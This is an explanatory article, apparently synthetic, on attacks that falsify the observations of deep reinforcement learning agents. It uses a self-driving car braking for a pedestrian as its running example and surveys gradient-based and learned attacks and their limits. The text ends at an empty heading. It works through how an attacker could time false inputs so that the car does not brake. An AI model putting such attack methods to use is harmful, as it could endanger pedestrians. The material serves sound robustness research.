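# Attacks on the observations of deep reinforcement learning agents and the safety of autonomous systems

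## How a deep reinforcement learning agent perceives and acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games and board games, to control robots and, mostly in simulation, to drive.

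A trained agent perceives the world only through its inputs, such as camera pixels or measured distances. Someone who can alter these inputs can therefore change what the agent does without changing the agent or the world. The research literature calls this person the adversary or attacker, and the agent the victim.

### The crosswalk as a decision problem

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it, and an attacker wants the car not to brake. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained an agent in simulation to brake for a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road. Their study doesn't include an attacker, but its details help illustrate the basic terms.

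The *state* is the true condition of the environment at one moment, such as the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position and direction, and how wet the road is. The *observation* is what reaches the agent through its sensors and software. In this system it is fifteen numbers: the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position (two coordinates) at each of the last five time steps. The *action* is one of four braking levels, from no braking to a deceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, and the agent chooses one every tenth of a second. The *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule that turns an observation into an action.

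Many papers, including this one, use "state" for whatever the agent receives. This loose usage does little harm when the sensors are accurate, but an attack on observations works by making what the agent receives differ from the environment's true state.

Even without an attacker, an agent's observations may not show the full state of its environment. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the screen images of old video games without access to the game's internal state. A single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so the network received the last four frames together. The five time steps in the braking system serve the same purpose, since successive positions show whether the pedestrian is walking. A problem in which the agent cannot observe the full state is called a partially observable Markov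 decision process. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat this model as closer to real tasks than one in which the agent has the full state. Because the braking agent's history is so short, five false reports in a row, covering half a second, leave no true information about the pedestrian in its input.

The *reward* comes from a formula that the designers write. Chae and colleagues used two penalties:

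- Braking costs (0.001·d² + 0.1) times the speed lost in that step, where d is the distance to the pedestrian along the road in metres. Braking from far away therefore costs more than braking close by.
- A collision costs 100 + 0.01·v², where v is the car's speed.

With speeds in metres per second, the agent loses about 0.5 points for one step of full braking 20 metres from the pedestrian and 101 points for a collision at 10 metres per second. The speed term was meant to reflect the worse injuries from a fast impact, but it adds less than 3 points to the collision penalty even at 60 km/h. The reward is therefore a rough measure of harm at best, which matters when a study of attacks reports only lost reward.

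The agent's aim is not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later ones discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 per step, a penalty of 101 for a collision two seconds (twenty steps) ahead counts as about 83 now, still far more than the penalty for stopping.

Chae and colleagues tested the agent trained on this reward in 10,000 trials at each of a range of times to collision. The time to collision is how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian at its initial speed, measured from when she starts to walk. When it was 1.5 seconds or more, the car hit nobody. The car also did not stop for pedestrians who stayed on the pavement. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection Using Deep Q-Network* (Mokhtari and Wagner, 2021) reports similar results for crowded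 intersections without traffic lights. Its agent avoided collisions in close to 100% of episodes, compared with under 40% for a standard rule-based controller, including at an intersection on which the agent had not trained.

These results are for truthful observations, with slight measurement noise in the case of Chae and colleagues. The policy rightly drives on when the pedestrian is on the pavement, and an attacker can exploit this by supplying observations that match that situation.

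### From observation to action

One of the two families of agent that appear most often in this literature chooses actions by their *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given situation is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN), the method used by both Mnih and colleagues and Chae and colleagues, has one output per action and computes all the Q-values in a single pass. If the outputs at the crosswalk are −60 for no braking, −31 for weak, −9 for medium and −4 for strong braking, the agent chooses strong braking because it has the highest Q-value. During training, the agent also takes some actions at random to try alternatives. After each action, the training algorithm moves that action's Q-value slightly towards the reward that followed plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.

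Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the other method, PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The network outputs a probability for each action, such as 80% for strong braking and 1% for none, and the agent samples its action from this distribution. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than about a fifth in one update. PPO also suits continuous actions, for which the network outputs the mean of a bell curve and the agent samples a value from that curve. Braking can be continuous too, as in *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019), which poses the same pedestrian problem with a real-valued braking action instead of a few fixed levels.

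The difference affects what an attacker has to achieve. A false observation has no effect on a given step of the DQN above unless it changes which Q-value is highest. If the agent controls a continuous brake, the size of the effect can vary, and a modest shift in the mean makes the braking somewhat weaker.

### Adversarial examples and gradients

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong output. The idea comes from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet assigned the photograph to a different class. They allowed much larger changes to handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the range from black to white, and one of their networks misread 89.4%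 of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Their explanation starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount, all the changes push the output in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output moves by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. The game-playing network of Mnih and colleagues has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs.

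Random changes to the inputs mostly cancel out, so their typical net effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. For 28,224 inputs with weights of equal size, a change aligned with the weights moves the output about 168 times as far as a random change of the same size. A policy's tolerance of ordinary sensor noise is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate an attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise in every pixel, the classifiers still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise.

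Anyone who has a deep network's weights can compute the *gradient* of its output with respect to its input, even though the network is not linear. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as the pixel grows slightly brighter. Training uses the same method, backpropagation, to find how the output depends on the weights, whereas the attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. The entries largest in magnitude mark the pixels with the most influence, and the sign of each entry shows whether brightening that pixel raises or lowers the output. For the car, a natural output to differentiate is the difference between the Q-values of strong braking and no braking.

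A gradient-based attack on a DQN must use the gradient of the Q-values, or of a smooth function of them, rather than that of the final choice of action. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that a DQN's choice stays the same under almost any tiny change of input, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

Researchers dispute how far the linear account explains real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were less linear along the direction of the gradient's signs than along random directions, and concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. The attacks work whether or not the account is right, but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input and can mislead about larger ones.

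Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first to present adversarial examples to a trained reinforcement learning agent. They found that small perturbations of the screen image sharply lowered the scores of game-playing agents. These attacks happen at *test time*, when the policy's weights are fixed and the attacker changes only the policy's input. *Poisoning* happens during training, when an attacker corrupts the experience from which the agent learns, so the finished policy is itself defective.

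### Two driving designs

Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, divide the flow of information through a self-driving car into perception, planning and control. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, and software may detect objects in it. A planner then chooses what to do, and a control layer operates the steering and brakes. A learned policy can handle a larger or smaller part of this process.

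In one design, which engineers call *end-to-end*, the policy reads camera images and outputs a driving action. *Learning to Play* (2026) uses the term in the same sense for video games, where the network learns actions from raw pixels without hand-made features. False data can enter such a policy at three places. An attacker can change the scene (for instance, with a printed patch on the road or on a sign), interfere with the camera, or break into the car's software and alter the image on its way to the network.

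In the other design, by Chae and colleagues, the policy reads a short list of positions and speeds from detection software. An attacker can still target the scene or the sensors, but this affects the policy only if the software then omits the pedestrian from the list or puts them in the wrong place. An attacker with access to the car's internal network can also change the numbers directly, after the software has produced them.

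It is not obvious which design is safer. Tiny changes to 15 inputs add up to far less than tiny changes to 28,224, roughly 1,900 times less if the weights are of similar size, which they may not be. But a list is easy to falsify outright, because changing a couple of coordinates puts the pedestrian back on the pavement. With an end-to-end policy, the attacker can compute a single gradient from the brake back to the pixels. With a list, the policy's gradient stops at the positions and speeds, so the attacker has to find another way to make the sensors and detection software report the desired values. That second step is often an attack on an image-recognition network and has little to do with reinforcement learning. Demontis and colleagues leave it outside their survey, and they note that some of the attacks they cover alter the information the agent receives and not the environment. Results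 from such attacks show how the policy responds to false data without showing how an attacker would supply it.

### Why errors matter more in a sequence

A driving agent's action changes the next state, so an error also affects later states, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change the next photograph.

At 50 km/h and 21 metres from the pedestrian, the car is about 1.5 seconds away. Full braking at 9.8 metres per second squared stops it in just under 10 metres. Chae and colleagues count anything closer than 3 metres to a crossing pedestrian as a collision, so the car has about 8 metres to spare. Each step of a tenth of a second without braking uses up 1.4 of them. If the false observation lasts for one step, the agent brakes at the next true one and avoids a collision. The car can still stop at least 3 metres from the pedestrian after five false steps, but after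 six no policy can achieve this, however accurate its later observations are.

In simulations by Chae and colleagues, the collision rate also rises steeply as the time to collision shortens, from zero at 1.5 seconds to 0.74% at 1.3, 18.85% at 1.1 and 61.29% at 0.9. The researchers attribute these collisions to cars that were going too fast to stop even under full braking. Hiding the pedestrian for 0.6 seconds would move a car's collision rate from zero towards 61.29%. The comparison is rough, since the pedestrian in the simulations had only just begun to walk.

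In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyze how errors accumulate when a program learns to copy an expert. If the program errs with probability p in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²p mistakes over T steps, because one mistake may lead to situations it never trained on. For p = 0.001 and T = 100, that is ten mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors were independent. The number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T when the program has trained on the situations its own actions lead to and the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

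The theorem is about imitation learning. A reinforcement learning agent has an advantage over an imitator because it learns by trial and error and so experiences the results of its own mistakes. Whether this helps under attack is less clear. The errors in the theorem occur by chance at some average rate, but an attacker can time a false observation for the half second when the car has no room to recover.

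## What counts as a false observation

At the crosswalk, the attacker reports that the pedestrian is standing on the pavement, but the true state does not change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard mathematical model of this situation, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a discount factor γ and transition probabilities p, which give the chance of each next state after a given state and action. The SA-MDP adds B, which assigns to each state s the set B(s) of states that the attacker may report in place of s.

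Each time step has four parts:

1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker, who knows s, picks a report ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent chooses an action a with probability π(a | ν(s)), where π is its policy.
4. The environment moves on from s, with probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and the reward depends on what really happened.

The false observation affects the world only by changing the agent's action. Later work has kept this definition. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the next true state also follows from the current true state.

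B(s) must be limited, because the problem is trivial if the attacker can report anything. Zhang and colleagues intend it to contain states close to the true one, such as those within a sensor's measurement error, but the definition allows any set of states. A false observation is therefore an accurate description of some state other than the true one. For the braking agent, B(s) could contain every list of positions within half a metre of the truth, or just two reports, the true one and one with the pedestrian on the pavement.

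Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker's rule ν depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. This doesn't weaken the attacker if the agent acts on the current observation alone. But the braking agent's input covers five time steps, so an attacker who wants the false observations to be consistent with each other has to remember the earlier ones. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies victims that search their past observations for signs of an attack, and so lets the attacker's choice depend on that history as well.

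### The strongest attacker against a fixed policy

Let Ṽ(s) be the return the agent can expect from state s when the attacker does as much damage as B allows. For a fixed policy π, it satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

From the inside outwards, the terms are:

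- R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next state, where the attacker is still active.
- The sum over s′ averages this quantity over the states that can follow the true state s.
- The sum over a averages over the agent's actions, with the probabilities that the policy gives for the false observation ŝ.
- The minimum selects the permitted ŝ with the lowest result.

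The false observation appears only in the policy term; the transitions and the reward use the true state.

The term γṼ(s′) makes the attacker plan ahead. The braking agent loses points for every step of braking, so an attacker who minimised only the next reward would make the car brake as hard as possible until a collision was imminent. The attacker suppresses braking only if the calculation includes the later collision.

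If the number of states is small, anyone who knows the policy and the environment can solve the equation by iteration. They start with Ṽ set to zero everywhere, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the results as the new Ṽ, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 passes are enough to reduce it to 1% of its initial size.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the attacker's task is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the actions are the false observations and the rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. A strongest attacker therefore exists under the usual conditions, and it never needs to choose at random. The agent's task is harder than the attacker's.

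### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues show this with an environment of three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 point each time it leaves state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. (The paper's printed transition table contains errors, but these rules reproduce its stated values.) The attacker may report any state as any other. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so an agent that earns a point at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

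Without an attacker, the best policy is to move on from state 1 and stay in states 2 and 3, which earns a point at every step. The attacker keeps an agent with this policy from ever earning a point. It reports state 1 as state 2, so the agent stays where staying earns nothing, and it reports states 2 and 3 as state 1, so the agent moves on where moving on earns nothing.

An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin at every step earns half a point per step on average, whatever the attacker reports. The table gives the values of several policies under the strongest attacker. The first four rows are from the paper, and the last two follow from the same equations.

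| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move on with probability 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on with probability 10% | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Move on with probability 1% | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but that isn't true here. Six of the eight deterministic policies stay in at least one state and move on from at least one other, and the attacker can reduce the value of all six to zero by swapping the reports. The other two are "always stay" and "always move on", and neither matches the coin toss from every starting state. Randomness helps because no report the attacker chooses can produce the wrong action with certainty.

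No policy does best from every state, either. "Always stay" earns the maximum of 100 from states 2 and 3, and a policy can match it there only if it always stays when it observes state 2 or 3. To earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes move on when it observes state 1. But the attacker can then report states 2 and 3 as state 1, which lowers their values below 100. The last two rows of the table show that moving less often raises the value of state 2 and lowers that of state 1. A designer can still choose the best policy for a known starting state or a chosen weighting of the states, but has to make that choice explicitly.

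The example is extreme because the attacker may report anything. The observations therefore carry no usable information, and every policy in the table that still earns any reward ignores them. A car that brakes for an occupied crosswalk and drives through an empty one has the same weakness as the policy in the first row if the attacker can swap the two reports, but nobody would want a car that brakes at random instead.

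### When a best policy exists, and what memory adds

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, B. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that no permitted false observation changes which action is best. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then also the best one under attack, and that it can be deterministic. To defend the assumption, they prove that if the true Q-values are continuous almost everywhere, it fails only in states within the perturbation budget ε of a state where two actions are equally good, or of a rare discontinuity. They argue that such states are very few when the budget is small and the task is complicated.

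The braking car meets one of these exceptions on every approach, when braking becomes better than waiting. A small falsification at that moment does little harm, because the two actions are almost equally good. The assumption fails if the attacker can make the pedestrian appear to be on the pavement, since the best action for that observation is to drive on. The model in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) allows only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. These results therefore cover faint changes to pixels but not the removal of a pedestrian from the observation.

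If the optimal policy withstands faint changes to observations, trained agents that fail under such changes must fail because of the networks that approximate it. Li and colleagues construct a problem in which a learned Q-function can be as close to the true one as desired on average and lead to a worse action in almost no states, yet almost every state has a damaging false observation near it. The agent would perform very well in tests without an attacker.

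An agent can be vulnerable to false observations even if it doesn't use a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an exact optimal policy for such an agent in a small grid with a goal and several traps. This policy was optimal only if the observations were true, and an attacker who could shift the agent's reported position by one cell made the agent run into a trap again and again.

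Memory can help the agent. When the attacker follows a fixed rule, the agent faces a partially observable process, in which past observations and actions carry information about the true state. For the same grid, a standard solver for such processes produced a controller with eight internal memory states that earned close to the maximum reward despite the attacker. But the controller faced only one known attacker, who did not adapt to it. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) treats the harder case, in which both sides choose their strategies. It argues that an agent with memory can earn more than any agent without it by detecting patterns in the observations, and presents what it describes as the first algorithm for approximating solutions to this case.

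Computing a good defence may still be impractical. According to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the defender's problem is NP-hard in general, even to approximate, once the attacker can falsify observations, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. If the attacker cannot falsify observations, the best memoryless defence can be computed efficiently.

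### How much return an attack can cost

Even where no best policy exists, the damage to a given policy has a limit. Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues compares the policy's normal value V(s) with its value under the strongest attacker:

largest V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · D, where α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest absolute reward)

D is the largest shift in the agent's action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause, across all states. The shift is measured by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if none of the actions that were possible before remain possible. For example, if the probability of strong braking falls from 80% to 70% and that of medium braking rises by ten percentage points, the distance is 0.1.

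With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802 times the largest reward. But all values lie between −100 and 100 times that reward, so two values can differ by at most 200 times it. The theorem adds information only if 19,802 · D is less than 200, which means D must be below about 0.0101. A shift of ten percentage points gives a limit of 1,980 times the largest reward, almost ten times the greatest possible loss.

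A small example suggests that this isn't simply the result of a loose proof. Suppose one action earns 1 point and leaves everything as it was, while the other, like a collision, is irreversible and loses 1 point at this and every later step. An agent that never takes the second action has a value of 100. If an attacker raises the probability of that action to 1% per step, the value falls to about −0.5. The loss is roughly half of the 200 possible, because the agent will probably make the irreversible mistake within the first hundred steps.

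In the same example, the loss approaches 20,000 · D for very small shifts, which slightly exceeds the theorem's bound, so the constant α is about 1% too small. The proof appears to omit a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one of its two terms. With the factor restored, α becomes 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward, and the bound is informative whenever D is below 1 − γ, here exactly 1%. Lowering γ to 0.9 would raise this threshold to 10%, but a collision 1.4 seconds ahead, about the time a car needs to stop from 50 km/h, would then count for less than a quarter of its penalty.

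The meaning of a 1% shift depends on the kind of agent. For a DQN, D is 0 if no permitted report changes the chosen action in any state, and 1 if even one does, so the theorem's bound on the loss is either zero or too loose to be useful. For a policy that samples its braking force from a bell curve, a 1% shift means moving the mean by about a fortieth of the standard deviation.

The theorem has been more influential as a guide to training than as a guarantee, because it gives a reason to penalise large shifts in action probabilities. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the same measure of shift to analyse how removing weights from a network affects its robustness.

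### Noise, altered dynamics, altered actions and hostile road users

Ordinary sensor noise also makes observations differ from the true state. In a partially observable process, the probability of each observation given the state is fixed and does not depend on the agent's policy, whereas the strongest attacker chooses the observation that most harms that policy. In the earlier braking calculation, it took six false observations in a row to make a collision unavoidable. An attacker would falsify exactly those six, while a detector that misses the pedestrian in 1% of steps, independently each time, has a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing her in all six.

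In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared random noise with a trained attacker on a simulated four-legged robot, allowing both the same maximum change to each input. The noise reduced the robot's average reward from 5,687 to 5,261. The attacker reduced it to −872, and the robot moved in the opposite direction.

Altered dynamics are a different problem. If the road is icier than in training, the brakes work less well, but the observations can still be true. Researchers model this as a *robust Markov decision process*, in which the worst transition probabilities from a permitted set apply. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a deterministic policy without memory is sufficient in this model. This differs from the SA-MDP because the agent still knows which state it is in, so it can choose the best action for each state separately. Under false observations,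 changing the response to one observation affects every state that the attacker can disguise with it. The methods used to study the two problems can still overlap. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) disturbs the environment's dynamics with gradient-based techniques that others had used to falsify observations.

An attacker could also alter the action itself, for example by cancelling the brake command before it reaches the brakes. The policy cannot prevent this, because it has already made the right choice. By contrast, an attacker who alters only observations can cause only actions that the policy would take for some permitted report. If the agent brakes hard for every report in B(s), such an attacker cannot stop it from braking.

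Hostile road users are the closest case. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that pedestrians and other drivers can influence what a car's camera records only by acting in the world, and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. To test whether such attackers can still succeed, they trained opponents against fixed victims in simulated games between two robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while the hostile one won 86% without ever standing up, by falling to the ground in contorted positions.

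The victim observed all of this correctly. When Gleave and colleagues replaced its observation of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position, the victim won 99% of episodes against the same hostile blocker, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%. So the hostile blocker won because of what the victim observed, not by physical obstruction. Opponents that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of these games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough.

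The hostile opponents were trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims, without access to the victims' networks. However, the results do not transfer directly to traffic. Gleave and colleagues chose games with a winner and a loser because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. For example, a pedestrian who keeps stepping towards the kerb can hold up a car that is right to slow down every time.

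In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated human and a robot work on opposite sides of a road that neither can cross, so that the human can affect the robot only by being seen. The state is unusual, but the agent observes it accurately, so in SA-MDP terms ν(s) = s throughout.

### A pattern painted on the road

Now suppose the attacker paints a pattern on the road in front of the crosswalk, and the car no longer brakes for the pedestrian. The camera records the paint accurately, and nobody has altered the data. Whether the car has received a false observation depends on where its sensing ends and its policy begins.

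If the policy receives a list of positions from detection software, the list is false because it omits a pedestrian who is there. The software misinterpreted an accurate image, but the policy receives a false observation just as if someone had edited the list. If the policy works directly from the image, its observation is true, because the image is a record of light and contains no statement about pedestrians that could be false. The network has misinterpreted true data, and the first visible sign of this is the wrong action. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues made a similar distinction between networks that extract the wrong features from an image, which is the weakness the painted pattern exploits, and policies that would fail even with perfect features.

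Researchers can still model the pattern as an SA-MDP, with the unpainted road as the true state and the image of the painted road as ν(s). This works as long as the paint doesn't change the tyres' grip or anyone's behaviour, so that the true state changes just as it would have without the paint. But the model gives the attacker too much power. The strongest attacker in the Bellman equation chooses a new false observation at every step, whereas the painter has to choose one pattern that works from every distance and angle as the car approaches. The value Ṽ(s) is therefore a lower limit on the agent's expected return on the painted road, and possibly a very pessimistic one. Franzmeyer and colleagues place such attacks in a separate category because these attacks usually assume that the attacker can physically modify the target.

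The difference also affects which defences work. Checking that the policy received the exact image the camera recorded could expose an attacker who edits images inside the car's network, but it would not detect the painted road, because the camera did record that image.

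## How a misleading observation is computed

When an environment has only a few states, repeatedly applying the Bellman equation finds the strongest attacker exactly. This is infeasible for a policy that takes images as input, because there are too many possible images. Researchers have instead built attacks that search for a damaging observation using gradients, estimates of the victim's future reward, or reinforcement learning. These attacks differ mainly in what they optimise.

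Most of the methods below date from 2017 to 2021 and were tested on agents that played video games or controlled simulated robots. Some later work changes what the observation depicts. For instance, the attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and can remove pedestrians from an image.

Two sets of invented Q-values for the braking agent help to compare the methods. The crosswalk values come from the earlier example and describe a moment when the car can only just stop in time. The other set describes an empty road, where braking brings only its small built-in penalty.

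| | No braking | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Crosswalk | −60 | −31 | −9 | −4 |

### One step away from the preferred action

In 2017, Huang and colleagues used the simplest objective, which is to make the agent less likely to take the action it prefers. For a DQN, the attacker first turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, y(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(b), where the sum runs over all actions b. The quantity to increase is J = −log y(a\*), where a\* is the preferred action. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the input and moves every input by the full budget ε in the direction that raises J:

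false observation = true observation + ε · sign(∇J)

Computing a misleading observation can take just one forward and one backward pass through the network. On four Atari games, pixel changes computed this way often cut the agents' scores by half or more, even though each pixel changed by at most a thousandth of the range from black to white. Agents trained with the DQN algorithm were more vulnerable than those trained with TRPO or A3C.

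The objective does not distinguish between a slightly worse action and a disastrous one. The gradient of J is the sum, over all other actions a, of y(a) · [∇Q(a) − ∇Q(a\*)], so each alternative is weighted by its current probability. At the crosswalk, the softmax gives strong braking 99.3%, medium braking 0.67% and weak braking about two trillionths, so the gradient almost entirely favours medium braking. If the attack succeeds, the car brakes a little less and the expected return falls from −4 to −9, a much smaller drop than the attacker wants.

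### Pushing towards the worst action

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) instead targeted the action with the lowest Q-value, a_w. Their attacker minimises −log y(a_w). At the crosswalk, a_w is no braking, and the gradient is very close to that of the difference between the Q-values of no braking and strong braking.

Their main attack computes this gradient once, tries several step lengths along it, and keeps the false observation whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. This check helps because a longer step may overshoot or have no effect. They also tried random sampling of perturbations with the same check, and repeated gradient steps without it. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, the main attack did the most damage, followed by random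 sampling. Repeated steps and the method of Huang and colleagues did worse. Random sampling probably did well because these tasks have only four and two inputs, respectively.

The ranking doesn't hold for images. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked DQN agents in seven Atari games in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, and in six of them, pushing the agent away from its best action did more damage than pushing it towards its worst. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the first attack reduced the agent's score from 21 to −10 and the second only to 14. The likely reason is that the attack budget was very small, in Pong a five-thousandth of the pixel range. Many small changes can stop the agent from choosing its best action, but they may not be enough to make it choose the worst one, and an attack that fails to do so may leave its choice unchanged. The exception was Road Runner, where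 the agent scored about a third as much under the second attack as under the first.

### Which state the value refers to

With continuous actions there is no list of Q-values to compare. Pattanaik and colleagues instead used the *critic*, a second network that estimates Q-values during training and plays no part in choosing actions afterwards. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this version. The attacker should look for a false observation ŝ that minimises

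Q(s, π(ŝ)),

the value of the agent's resulting action in the true state s. But the gradient in the 2017 attack followed Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value that the action would have if the false observation were true.

At the crosswalk, an observation of an empty road makes the agent drive on, which is worth −60 in the true state and 0 in the depicted one. An attacker who minimises the value in the depicted state would reject this observation and look for one that shows a worse situation, such as a closer pedestrian, which would make the car brake harder. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version, which minimises the value in the true state, more successful.

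Even the corrected attack depends on the critic's accuracy. PPO agents lack a suitable critic, because PPO learns only the value V(s) of a situation and not the value of each action in it. Minimising V(ŝ) instead repeats the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed two attacks that don't need the victim's critic.

The *maximal action difference* attack looks for the observation that changes the agent's action most. For a policy that outputs the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a bell curve over braking force, with σ the same in every state, it maximises

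[μ(s) − μ(ŝ)]² / σ².

This expression is zero at the true observation and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and gives the search no direction to follow. The search therefore adds random noise to move away from this point. The attack also treats increases and decreases in the action the same, so braking much harder counts as much as braking much less.

The *robust Sarsa* attack trains a new critic by watching the finished agent at work. Sarsa is an old method for learning Q-values from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. The new critic minimises

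Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²,

where the maximum is over actions â close to a. The first sum makes each Q-value agree with the reward and the Q-value that follow it. The second penalises Q-values that change sharply when the action changes slightly, since such jumps would send the attacker in useless directions. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The attacker then minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)) as before, which still requires access to the policy network.

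The results suggest that a large change in action need not be harmful. A simulated two-legged walker earned 4,620 points without an attack, 4,469 under maximal action difference and 914 under robust Sarsa. Both attacks cut a simulated humanoid's score from 5,271 points to about 1,100, while the attack that minimised V(ŝ) did no measurable damage.

### Why the worst action now may not be the worst later

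A Q-value assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after the current step, so an attacker who intends to keep interfering has to plan without that assumption.

An attacker who always pushes the braking agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value makes the same mistake as one who minimises only the next reward. Both make the agent brake hard on the empty road before the crosswalk. One second of hard braking slows the car from 50 to about 15 km/h, and at that speed it can stop in less than a metre. A more effective attacker leaves the agent alone on the empty road and interferes only when the agent should brake.

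Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this point with a small grid. The agent's best route and the route to the worst cell share a cell, and both leave it to the right. An attacker who always makes the agent's preferred action less likely therefore makes it less likely to move right from the shared cell and reach the worst one.

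Qiaoben and colleagues propose that the attacker first train a *deceptive policy*, an agent that earns as little reward as possible in the same environment, and then choose observations that make the victim's action probabilities resemble those of the deceptive policy. For a self-driving car, the deceptive policy would keep up speed and not brake at a crosswalk. They report lower victim rewards than earlier attacks achieved in the vast majority of their environments. The attack's theoretical advantage holds only for a suitable perturbation budget, because the deceptive policy doesn't take into account how the victim responds to the permitted observations and may choose actions that none of those observations can make the victim take.

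### Learning the attack

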